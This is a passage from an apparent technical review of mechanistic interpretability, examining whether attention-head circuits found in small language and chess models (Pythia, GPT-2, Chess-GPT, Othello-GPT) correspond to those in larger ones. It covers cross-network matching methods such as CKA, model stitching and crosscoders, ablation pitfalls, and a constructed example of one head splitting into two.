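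Even two searches on the same network with the same kind of words often found different circuits. In the largest network, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, but each circuit worked about as well on the examples from another search as on its own. For networks with 160 million parameters or more, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

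That shared core contained a disproportionate number of heads that attend to the previous token. In every network above 70 million parameters, it was also rich in heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. Together, these two kinds of head can do the copying. The first marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find what to copy. So here too, the method seems to recur across sizes, although the list of connections varies. If repeated searches of a single network find different connections, then finding different connections in a larger network doesn't show that it uses a different method.

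Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that network size accounted for 92.3% of the variation in the circuits' performance, and the frequency band of the words for 3.4%. They think the effect of size probably comes from how well each network does the task, rather than from mechanisms changing with size. One weak network in the comparison is enough to give size a large share of the variation, and the smallest network was right only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the words, while all the others were right at least 92.9% of the time.

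Combining networks of different sizes can also create a correlation that none of them has on its own. The table gives averages for each network, and its last column is the share of connections that appeared in all five conditions.

| Parameters | Possible connections | Share of them in the circuit | Common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | 50.7% |
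| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | 27.2% |

The last two columns put the networks in the same order. Networks whose circuits take up a larger share of the network also have circuits with more in common, which produces a correlation of 0.96 when all the networks are pooled. Within a single network, the average correlation was 0.01, so larger circuits didn't tend to have more in common with the others. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and similar reversals appeared in 47 of the 80 comparisons between a circuit's structure and its performance.

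This mistake is even easier to make when comparing chess models. Karvonen compared two networks, and any two measures that differ between two networks will correlate perfectly. The 16-layer Chess-GPT represents the board more accurately, has more heads and scores better against Stockfish than the other network, but this comparison alone can't show which of these differences depends on which.

The table also complicates the link between a network's size and the size of its circuit. The billion-parameter network has only 16 layers with 8 heads each, so it has fewer possible connections than the 160-million-parameter one. Its copying circuit is smaller too, at about

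0.091 × 10,009 ≈ 910

connections against roughly 1,410. These counts are only rough guides, because the researchers chose a different cut-off for each network. Still, they suggest that a circuit's size may depend more on how many components the network has than on how many parameters.

### When removing the best heads does little

Circuit searches start from a task. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, started from the weights instead, and measured how well what one component writes to the residual stream lines up with what a later one reads:

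C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The first component writes to the stream through the matrix W, and the second reads from it through the matrix R. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C² averages 1/d for random directions in a stream of d numbers. Rotating the whole stream leaves C unchanged, so C can be compared between networks whose streams are oriented differently.

Wang then used the unusually strong links to sort each network's heads into groups, and ablated the group that held most of the five strongest induction heads. To measure copying, Wang gave each network 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and recorded how much easier the second block was to predict. These are the percentages of that advantage that disappeared:

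| Network | Heads in the group | Top five heads removed | Whole group removed | Same number of other heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

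(A figure above 100% means that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first one.)

Removing the five best induction heads badly damages copying in GPT-2 small but barely affects it in GPT-2 large, where other heads in the group can do the copying instead. A test therefore has to be able to remove more heads from larger networks. Five heads are 3.5% of all the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. That difference can't be the whole explanation, though, since five heads are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B and removing them still reduced copying by 41.3%.

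The larger groups are also less informative. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of all heads, and it would be surprising if the network could copy normally without them. Wang also removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, which destroyed 90.5% of copying, but half of those heads had to come from the group itself. In GPT-Neo-125M, random removals did so much damage that Wang treats the result as a caveat.

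Wang found a group of heads separately in each network and didn't match individual heads across networks. The map also shows which components could communicate, but not which ones do so on a given input. It supports the view that larger networks contain a similar copying system with more backup, but doesn't establish that the systems work the same way internally.

### Similar sizes, different designs

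Comparisons between families are less encouraging. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the indirect-object task on three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but sends each token through only 8 of the 64 sets of neurons in a layer. Xu picked heads by their attention patterns, removed them, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

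| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each network depends most on a different kind of head. Xu found similarly mixed results on three other tasks. No two of the twelve combinations of task and network had both the same main kind of head and the same size of effect.

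Accuracy overstates the differences between the three networks. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so those heads still help to separate the names. OLMoE also often ranks some other word above both names, so a rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it chooses better between them.

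The Pythia column seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found working name-movers throughout the family. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study chose its heads. Tigges and colleagues required a head to pass a test of its function and to affect the answer, while Xu took the five heads whose attention best fitted the pattern. Many heads attend to "Mary" without contributing much to the answer. Removing only the name-movers from Pythia 1B seemed to help, but when Xu removed the S-inhibition heads as well, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6% and the wrong name got the higher average score. The later part of the circuit therefore does matter in that network.

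A difference in design can also reverse how circuits change with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, a family in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. Qwen2.5's circuits are more concentrated than Pythia's at similar sizes. Above a certain size, the Qwen2.5 circuit for recalling facts abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck, whereas the Pythia results would suggest that it should involve more and more heads. The two families were also trained on different text, so the attention design may not be the only cause.

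This is a reason to be careful about applying an explanation of Leela to Maia-3, or one of Othello-GPT to Chess-GPT, even when the networks are about the same size.

### What separate training runs would add

The evidence that small networks are a good guide to large ones comes mainly from the Pythia models and from tasks that small networks already do well. Much of the evidence against this comes from comparing different model families, or from examining individual heads and connections. These findings conflict less than they seem to. For a simple task within one family, the evidence favours the same broad method at different sizes, but it gives no reason to expect the same number of heads or the same effect from ablating one head.

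Neither reading has been tested against the variation between training runs. Tigges and colleagues followed one run at each size, so all 154 checkpoints at a given size come from the same run. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit search, but on the same trained weights. Xu had one network of each design, so some of the differences between OLMo and OLMoE could come from chance variation in training.

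This could matter a great deal. Suppose that chess networks split evenly between two methods, whatever their size, much as the GPT-2 networks of Li, Guo and Andreas did on permutations. Someone who trained one 8-layer and one 16-layer network would then find different methods half the time:

2 × ½ × ½ = ½

With three networks of each depth, the chance that all the shallow ones use one method and all the deep ones use the other is only

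2 × (½)⁶ = 1/32

or about 3%. A few extra runs of a 25-million-parameter network would cost little next to training one large language model, so chess is a good place to do this experiment.

### Why chess networks may behave differently

All but the weakest Pythia network ended up about equally good at the tasks that Tigges and colleagues chose. When a small network already does a task well, a new method can do little to improve a larger network's performance. Larger chess networks, however, still track the board more accurately than smaller ones, so training could favour a different method in the larger ones.

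The indirect-object circuit is also short, taking three steps however many layers the network has. Finding it in a deeper network therefore tells us little about board tracking, which may be limited by the number of layers.

A general language model has to divide its heads and neurons among many tasks, and choosing between two names is only a very small one. But Chess-GPT needs the board for nearly every move it predicts. Its main mechanisms could be more stable as a result, because training puts constant pressure on them, or any extra capacity could be used to change them.

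Tigges and colleagues suggest that networks learn tasks in order of how often they come up, which would explain why different sizes of Pythia learned the same task at similar times. If that holds for chess, small and large networks should agree most on ordinary moves and least on rare rules such as en passant, which a small network might never learn properly. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

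Looking up an earlier copy of a word is the language-model mechanism closest to something a chess network needs. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" in a sentence to the first. In a network that reads one square at a time, the same kind of head could attend from the token f1 to the last move that touched f1, which would help to identify the piece there. It is therefore sensible to look for these heads in chess networks of several sizes. But the smallest Pythia network that learned the indirect-object task did so without duplicate-token heads, so a small chess network might not need them either.

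## Finding the counterpart of a mechanism in a larger model

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of two heads changes their numbers but not the layer's output. Which number a head ends up with after training is therefore a matter of chance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained an eight-layer language model six times, from different random starting weights, to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads. In one copy, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

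Researchers therefore have to match heads by something other than their numbers.

### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond. The table applies them to an own-move head in Othello, an attention head that averages over the earlier moves of the player about to move.

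| Correspondence | Claim about an own-move head in two networks |
|---|---|
| Functional | Removing it makes both networks lose track of discs that this player's moves placed or flipped |
| Developmental | Both networks acquire it after about the same number of training games |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer of both, or at the same fraction of their depth |
| Relational | In both, it reads flip markers from earlier MLP layers, and later flipping neurons read its output |
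| Configurational | In both, its value and output matrices turn the direction for "yours" into the direction for "mine" |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum needed to say that two networks have the same circuit. The other correspondences make a match more convincing and can reveal differences, such as a head that does the same job but appears later in training.

Each network's residual stream has its own axes, so researchers have to express both matrices in terms of probe directions before they can check the configurational claim.

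For relational claims, researchers could use Wang's coupling score C, but its chance level depends on the width of the stream. A C² of 0.01 is about 5 times chance in a stream of 512 numbers and 10 times chance in one of 1,024. Wang therefore converts each score into standard deviations from chance. But between 70% and 89% of head pairs are far from chance, some coupled much more strongly than chance and others much more weakly. Since statistical significance isn't enough to identify a counterpart, researchers would have to compare which links are strongest.

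### Consistent in time, less so in place

Trott tested the developmental and positional correspondences on heads that attend to the previous token. The score for head h in a text of n tokens is the average weight it gives to that token:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

Trott studied Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size and 16 checkpoints from each run. At all four sizes, strong previous-token heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and ended with higher scores.

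The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Some of this correlation is expected, because any kind of head that forms during training produces a rising curve, so the shared time of onset is better evidence.

The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter network, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the layers differed even more between model sizes. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different score, although the developmental results did not. Because Trott measured only attention, it isn't certain that these heads perform the same function.

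To match mechanisms in chess or Othello networks by when they appear in training, researchers would need checkpoints from several training runs. Even then, timing could show that two networks acquire own-move heads at the same stage, but if several heads appear together, it could not show which head in one network corresponds to which in the other.

### Scoring what a head reads

A simple behavioural score for an own-move head is

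S_h = average over i of ( Σ A_h(i, j) for own moves j − Σ A_h(i, j) for the opponent's moves j )

Computing the score requires only the attention weights on a set of games and a record of who made each move. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to moves by the player about to move, and −1 means it all goes to the opponent's moves. A head that spreads its weight evenly scores close to 0. In Othello, the record has to come from the actual games because players sometimes miss a turn.

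The score gives a list of candidates, but too many heads score highly for it to identify the counterpart. In the eight-layer Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, about 26 of the 64 heads attend mainly to the player about to move.

Thresholds are also hard to carry over. Xu divides a head's attention to its target positions by 1 / (T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. This is the weight each non-target position would get if attention were spread evenly across the non-targets. A head counts as part of a copying circuit if the ratio is at least 50. Xu set this threshold on one Pythia network and then checked it on three others. It was slightly too strict for one of them, where the heads it selected captured 94% of the full circuit's effect. In a 60-move Othello game, about half the moves are a player's own, so T − k is about 30 and even a head that attended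 only to those moves couldn't reach 50.

### Where to look

The easiest way to narrow the search is by relative depth, which is a head's layer divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 8 corresponds to layer 6 of 16. This fits Chess-GPT, whose record of the board is most accurate three-quarters of the way through the network at both model sizes. In the smaller Othello networks, however, the record at a given layer hardly depended on how many layers came after it, so the counterpart of a head in layer 3 would also be in layer 3 of a deeper network.

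Language models don't follow the rule closely either. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, looked for the layer of a larger network whose activations correlated best with those of a chosen layer in a smaller one. The halfway point of the six-layer Pythia-70M matched a point only a third of the way through the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. Relative depth is a safer guide to where to start looking than to which layers to rule out.

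### Comparing what heads write

Board games allow a more specific comparison, because probes can translate a head's output into squares. For each square s, let d_s be the probe's direction for "mine" minus its direction for "yours", fitted just after the head's layer. Let o_h be the head's output. Then

w_h(s) = average of o_h · d_s when s is mine − average of o_h · d_s when s is yours

This gives each head a profile of 64 numbers, one per square, measuring how strongly the head writes that square's correct owner. Researchers can compare two heads' profiles by cosine similarity even if their networks have different widths, because they fit the probe directions separately in each network.

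The method detects only what the probes measure, so a head that passes flip markers to a later layer might have a profile near zero. Neighbouring discs also tend to have the same owner, so a head that writes information only about D3 may seem to write about D4 as well. Fitting all the squares jointly would reduce this problem.

### Similar activations

Other methods need no labels. Researchers run both networks on the same n inputs and put the activations into two matrices X and Y, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is then

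CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either network's stream is rotated. A related method measures the distances between each network's representations of the same inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used this second method to compare how networks represent emotions and found a correlation of 0.919 between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

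A high similarity score between two networks doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Two chess networks that read the same games will both separate openings from endgames, however they track the pieces, and this raises the score. Comparing positions at the same move number would remove some of this effect, and a network with random weights would give a baseline.

Researchers can also correlate individual features. For each feature i in one network, *Towards Universality* (2024) takes the highest correlation with any feature j in the other:

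ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where v is a feature's activation on each token. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features in this way between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and between Gemma-2 networks with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They sometimes found that several features had the same best partner. Their main results leave these cases out, which slightly raised the similarity scores. That is reasonable for measuring overall similarity, but it discards the cases that would show a mechanism splitting in two.

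### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching learns a map from one network's residual stream to the other's. Chen and colleagues trained a map up from the smaller network A to the larger network B and another one down:

U(h_A) = h_A P + b

D(h_B) = h_B Q + c

Training minimised the error of each map and the error from mapping a state to the other network and back. After training, one network started the computation and the other finished it. The table shows the resulting prediction loss on ordinary text (lower is better).

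| Networks | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The larger GPT-2 network could continue from the smaller one's states, but it did no better than the smaller network alone. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on the translated states of Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. The same test would show whether a board probe trained on the 8-layer Chess-GPT works on the 16-layer version.

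*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used similar maps over a much wider range of model sizes. Vitenko found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model continue with a solution instead of rechecking its work, then mapped it into three larger models at about 70% of their depth. The table shows how much shorter their answers to maths questions became.

| Model | Layer | Mapped direction | Random direction, same map |
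|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26 of 36 | 31.9% | −6.6% |
| 30 billion | 34 of 48 | 30.2% | −7.2% |
| 235 billion | 67 of 94 | 35.1% | −3.5% |

The reduction was 30.2% in the original model, so the direction kept its effect in a model over 100 times as large, although Vitenko had to tune its strength for each model. (In the largest model, the random direction was tested on a different set of questions.) Much of the rest did not carry over, as mapping the 8-billion-parameter model's states to the small model and back preserved only 58% of their variance.

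States mapped from one model to another can also fit closely but fail when the larger model has to use them. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Replacing the larger model's states with the mapped ones reduced the share of outputs containing the correct answer from 8.8% to 0.25%, while reinserting its own states in the same way changed nothing. The mapped vectors were far too short, but correcting their length raised the share only to 0.76%.

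A cosine of 0.97 leaves an error of

√(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.24

or about a quarter of the state's length, which could easily contain what the network needed. Chen and colleagues may have done better partly because they trained on states at their normal length, and because ordinary text is a more forgiving test than questions that take several steps of reasoning.

Even a perfect stitch would match only what two chess networks store, not how they compute it.

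### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more networks at once. It reads both networks' activations on the same input, computes one set of features, and reconstructs each network from them:

f = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f and x̂_B = D_B f

Here σ keeps only the strongest features. Each feature has a direction in both networks, and the lengths of these directions show where it matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the share

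R_A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to network A, and a value near 0.5 means that both networks share it.

The method is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both networks reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced this bias by reserving some features for each network. In a simulation with known answers, their version found more of the truly exclusive features but also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. They used it to compare GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter model and found a feature in the larger model that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

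*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) trained crosscoders on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a further-trained copy of it, and a 7-billion-parameter model, correcting the lengths for the larger model's wider stream. The larger model accounted for more than half the total length in only 42 features, or 30 when a different 7-billion-parameter model was used. These low counts may overstate how much the models overlap, because the larger model's length had to exceed the combined length of two nearly identical smaller models. A crosscoder trained on one model of each size would give a fairer count.

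Models that share a feature may not use it in the same way. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a common dictionary of features on four language models of about a billion parameters each. It explained 80% of the variance in their activations, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. Scores for how clear a feature's text description was had correlations above 0.9 between models, but scores for how the feature affected the output had a correlation of only 0.48. Two chess networks could likewise share a feature for a pinned knight but use it differently when choosing a move.

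### One head in eight layers, two in sixteen

The following example is constructed, with layers numbered from one. In an 8-layer Othello network, own-move head L3H2 writes the owner of each of the 64 squares. In a 16-layer network, L6H5 does this for the 32 squares on the left and L7H1 for the 32 on the right. No other head writes owners, each head writes equally strongly to every square it covers, and the squares' owners vary independently.

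The profile of L3H2 is 1 for every square, and that of L6H5 is 1 for half the squares and 0 for the rest. Their cosine similarity is

32 / (√64 · √32) ≈ 0.71

The result is the same for L7H1. Adding the two profiles reproduces that of L3H2 exactly.

| Method | Result | Does it show the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Head number | L3H2, an unrelated head in the larger network | No |
| Own-move score | High for L6H5 and L7H1 | No, since two full copies of L3H2 would also score high |
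| Relative depth | Layer 6 | No, it misses L7H1 |
| Profiles, one head at a time | 0.71 for each half | Only as two partial matches |
| Profiles, pairs of heads | 1.00 for the two together | Yes |
| CKA of head outputs | 0.71 for each half, 1.00 for both | Yes, if it includes pairs |
| Stitching after layers 3 and 6 | Left half transfers, right half doesn't | No, half the record seems to be missing |
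| Stitching after layers 3 and 7 | The whole record transfers | No, it reports a complete match |
| Crosscoder after layers 3 and 7 | A shared feature for each square | Only after tracing each feature to the head that writes it |

If the crosscoder read the larger network after layer 6 instead, the 32 features for the right half would seem to belong only to the smaller network. *ChronoLens* (2026) warns that the lengths of a crosscoder's directions can also overstate differences when several features split one shared mechanism, and it compares the number of exclusive features with the number in a control crosscoder. For chess, a natural control would be a crosscoder trained on two networks of the same size from different training runs.

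When researchers match one head at a time, the result depends on the matching rule. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes two rules for features, which work equally well for heads. Both link every pair whose similarity reaches a threshold. Maximum matching then chooses as many one-to-one pairs as possible, while exclusive matching keeps a pair only if neither member has another link. These are the results for the example, and for an uneven version in which L6H5 covers 40 squares and L7H1 covers 24:

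| Split | Similarities | Threshold | Maximum matching | Exclusive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.7 | One half matches, the other seems new | No match |
| 32 and 32 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.8 | No match | No match |
| 40 and 24 | 0.79 and 0.61 | 0.7 | L6H5 matches | L6H5 matches |

The uneven split is the most misleading, because both rules match L3H2 cleanly to L6H5 and miss that L7H1 performs part of the function. Searching in the other direction helps, because matching each head in the larger network to its best counterpart in the smaller one pairs both L6H5 and L7H1 with L3H2.

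Real games would make the split harder to see. If a player who owns more of the left side also tends to own more of the right, each half resembles the whole. Suppose that researchers reduce each head's output to one number, such as its total over the squares it covers, and that the totals for the two halves have a correlation of 0.5. Each half then correlates with the whole at

√((1 + 0.5) / 2) ≈ 0.87

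which would pass either threshold. Comparing the profiles square by square avoids this if the probes can separate the squares.

Allowing combinations of heads creates the opposite risk, a false match. A 16-layer network with eight heads per layer has 128 heads, and a weighted sum of 128 profiles can usually reproduce any list of 64 numbers exactly. Limiting the search to pairs leaves 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 combinations, few enough to test all of them. Researchers could choose the best pair on one set of games and check it on another. They could then repeat the search with the squares of L3H2's profile shuffled to see how good a match arises by chance. A pair that passes both checks is a proposed counterpart, and ablation can then test whether it performs the same function.

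## Testing whether the counterpart does the same work

A head can attend to the same moves as a head in another network, and write similar information, without having the same effect on the output. In Xu's tests of Pythia 1B, for example, the network did slightly better without the five heads that looked most like name-movers. To test a proposed counterpart, researchers have to change it and check whether the network's output changes as the explanation predicts.

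### How much a circuit reproduces, and how much remains without it

The standard measures come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Let F(M) be the score of the whole network M on a task, and F(C) the score after removing everything outside the circuit C. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces. A faithful circuit has a small gap

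|F(M) − F(C)|

On average, the whole network gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong name. The circuit alone fell short of this margin by 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the margin.

Completeness is about how little remains without the circuit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chess network has two separate groups of heads and either is enough to show that e2 is empty. A circuit made of the first group is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the second group can do the job without it. To catch this, Kevin Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components K from both the circuit and the network:

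|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

If K is the whole first group, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the network still produces the answer, so the gap is large. In a complete circuit, the gap is small for every K.

There are too many possible sets to test them all. For the GPT-2 circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal score. The circuit could do most of the task, but it left out parts that the network could fall back on.

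### Heads that step in for others

When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. They suspected that these backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it can't depend on any one of them. Karvonen trained both versions of Chess-GPT without dropout, so if Wang and colleagues are right, these networks should have fewer backup heads than GPT-2.

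Even without backups, a task can be divided among so many heads that no single one seems to matter. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn made-up labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. They calculated a score by subtracting the log-probability of the wrong label from that of the right one, in nats (natural-log units). In Llama-3.2-3B, they removed 288 heads one at a time, and no removal changed the score by more than 0.12 nats. They then removed 24 heads that each seemed to suppress the right label slightly. Removing all 24 together raised the score by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 nats for 24 random heads.

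A test of a larger chess network therefore has to remove candidates in groups as well as singly.

### Removing the right thing

An ablation can also fail because of a programming mistake. If zₕ is the weighted average that head h computes and Wₕ is its part of the output projection, the attention layer adds

Σₕ zₕWₕ

to the residual stream. Removing head h means setting zₕ to zero, or to its average, before the projection. After the projection, every number in the output mixes contributions from all the heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads and a stream of 768 numbers, so it is tempting to zero the first 64 numbers of the layer's output and call this removing the first head. That deletes a slice of every head's contribution instead.

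*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on a task that required copying a repeated word. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the wrong and right methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The same mistake would be easy to make in Chess-GPT, where each of the eight heads has 64 of the 512 numbers.

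Huang also compared the five best heads with random ones, using half of the examples to choose the best heads and the other half to test them. The table shows the average drop in log-probability, in nats, from removing one head. The layer-matched heads are random heads from the same layers as the five best.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
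| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the chosen heads hurt copying more than removing any of 1,000 random draws of heads. But it also hurt performance on simple sums, which don't involve copying. The extra harm to copying, compared with sums, was only weakly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). So the heads clearly matter, but they may not be specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the effect did seem to be specific to copying (p = 0.001).

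These controls average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they can't measure the effect of removing five heads together. To measure that, researchers have to remove all five heads in each random group at once and run the network again.

In both tasks, accuracy was a poor measure of the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small copied correctly 99.5% of the time, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Its score on the sums was already zero and couldn't fall. Chess-GPT's legal-move rates are just as close to 100% as the copying score, and log-probabilities would show damage that doesn't change those rates.

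### Faithful circuits with different parts

Two circuits can be equally faithful and still have little in common. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They measure faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the whole network's normal score and 0 is its score on an altered input:

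F = (y_circuit − y_altered) / (y_normal − y_altered)

The table shows four of the six search methods run on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. "Patched" means that components outside the circuit were given their activations from the altered input, and "zeroed" means that their activations were set to zero. The last column compares each circuit's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the accepted circuit.

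| Search method | Faithfulness, patched | Faithfulness, zeroed | Accepted heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T's circuit scores well on both tests, although none of its top 15 components is an accepted head. Twelve of the 15 are MLP layers, which Kevin Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of their search, so at most three could have matched. The circuit also includes components outside the top 15, and accepted heads may be among them. Still, finding a faithful circuit in a larger chess network wouldn't by itself show that the network uses the same mechanism as the small one.

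The choice of ablation can reverse the result. In a chat model, Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests that scored 0.85 when they patched the rest of the model and −2.61 when they zeroed the rest, because the circuit on its own pushed the output towards compliance. A circuit should also outperform a random one of the same size. In Gemma-2-2B, the indirect-object circuit had a perfect patching score but was only 1.2 times as good as a random one.

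### Replacing a head with its explanation

Ablation tests whether a head matters. To test whether an explanation of the head is right, researchers can delete the head's output and insert what the explanation predicts. For an averaging head, the prediction is

õₕ(i) = Σⱼ āₕ(i, j) · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the real value at position j, and āₕ(i, j) is the average weight that the head gives, in other games, to a move by the same player at the same distance. If the head takes a fixed average, the replacement should have little effect on later layers.

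Let y be any measure of performance, such as the accuracy of a board probe. The share of the head's contribution that the explanation recovers is

R = (y_predicted − y_removed) / (y_intact − y_removed)

For example, if accuracy is 99% normally, 94% without the heads and 98% with their predicted outputs, then R = 4/5, or 80%.

The closest existing test for an averaging head is the test of the previous colour circuit in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. It compared the predicted attention output with the real one but didn't run the later layers on the prediction. The mismatches could be harmless, if later layers correct them, or they could be what makes the board accurate. Singh and colleagues ran the rest of the network after replacing neurons with decision trees, and doing the same for heads would be straightforward.

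A prediction that works on familiar inputs may fail on longer ones. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for attention weights on prompts with twelve examples. It predicted the weights when each label appeared only once, but failed with eighteen examples. In chess, researchers could estimate the average weights from games of up to 40 moves and test them on games of 80 moves.

### Swapping part of the board between networks

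Stitching maps one network's whole state into another network. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks do a task in the same way. The map may rely on information that the first network stores but never uses. It also only has to produce states that work in the second network, and these may cover little of that network's normal range.

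A more selective test builds on the interchange intervention. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it, researchers run a model on one input but fix some of its variables at the values they would have on another. Grant extends this to two networks. Each network gets a fitted rotation, Q, that gathers the relevant information into a few dimensions. A mask D then selects those dimensions, and the swap is

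h′ = Q_B⁻¹ [(1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Network B keeps most of its own state, h_B, and receives only the selected part from network A. Swaps have to work in both directions.

In a constructed example, the small network is given a game that began 1.e4, so e2 is empty. The large network is given 1.d4 d5, where the pawn on e2 blocks the bishop on f1. Researchers copy only the record of e2 from the small network into the large one. If the two records mean the same thing, the large network should now treat Bd3 as a possible move and stop predicting moves by the e-pawn. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted change, measured on games not used to fit the rotations.

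The map has to stay simple because, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a flexible enough map can match almost any network to any algorithm. They matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. A rotation is much more restricted, but researchers should still run the same fit on untrained chess networks and subtract the resulting score.

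### A proposed test for Chess-GPT

The rest of this section is a proposal for comparing 8-layer and 16-layer versions of Chess-GPT. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and the thresholds below are starting points.

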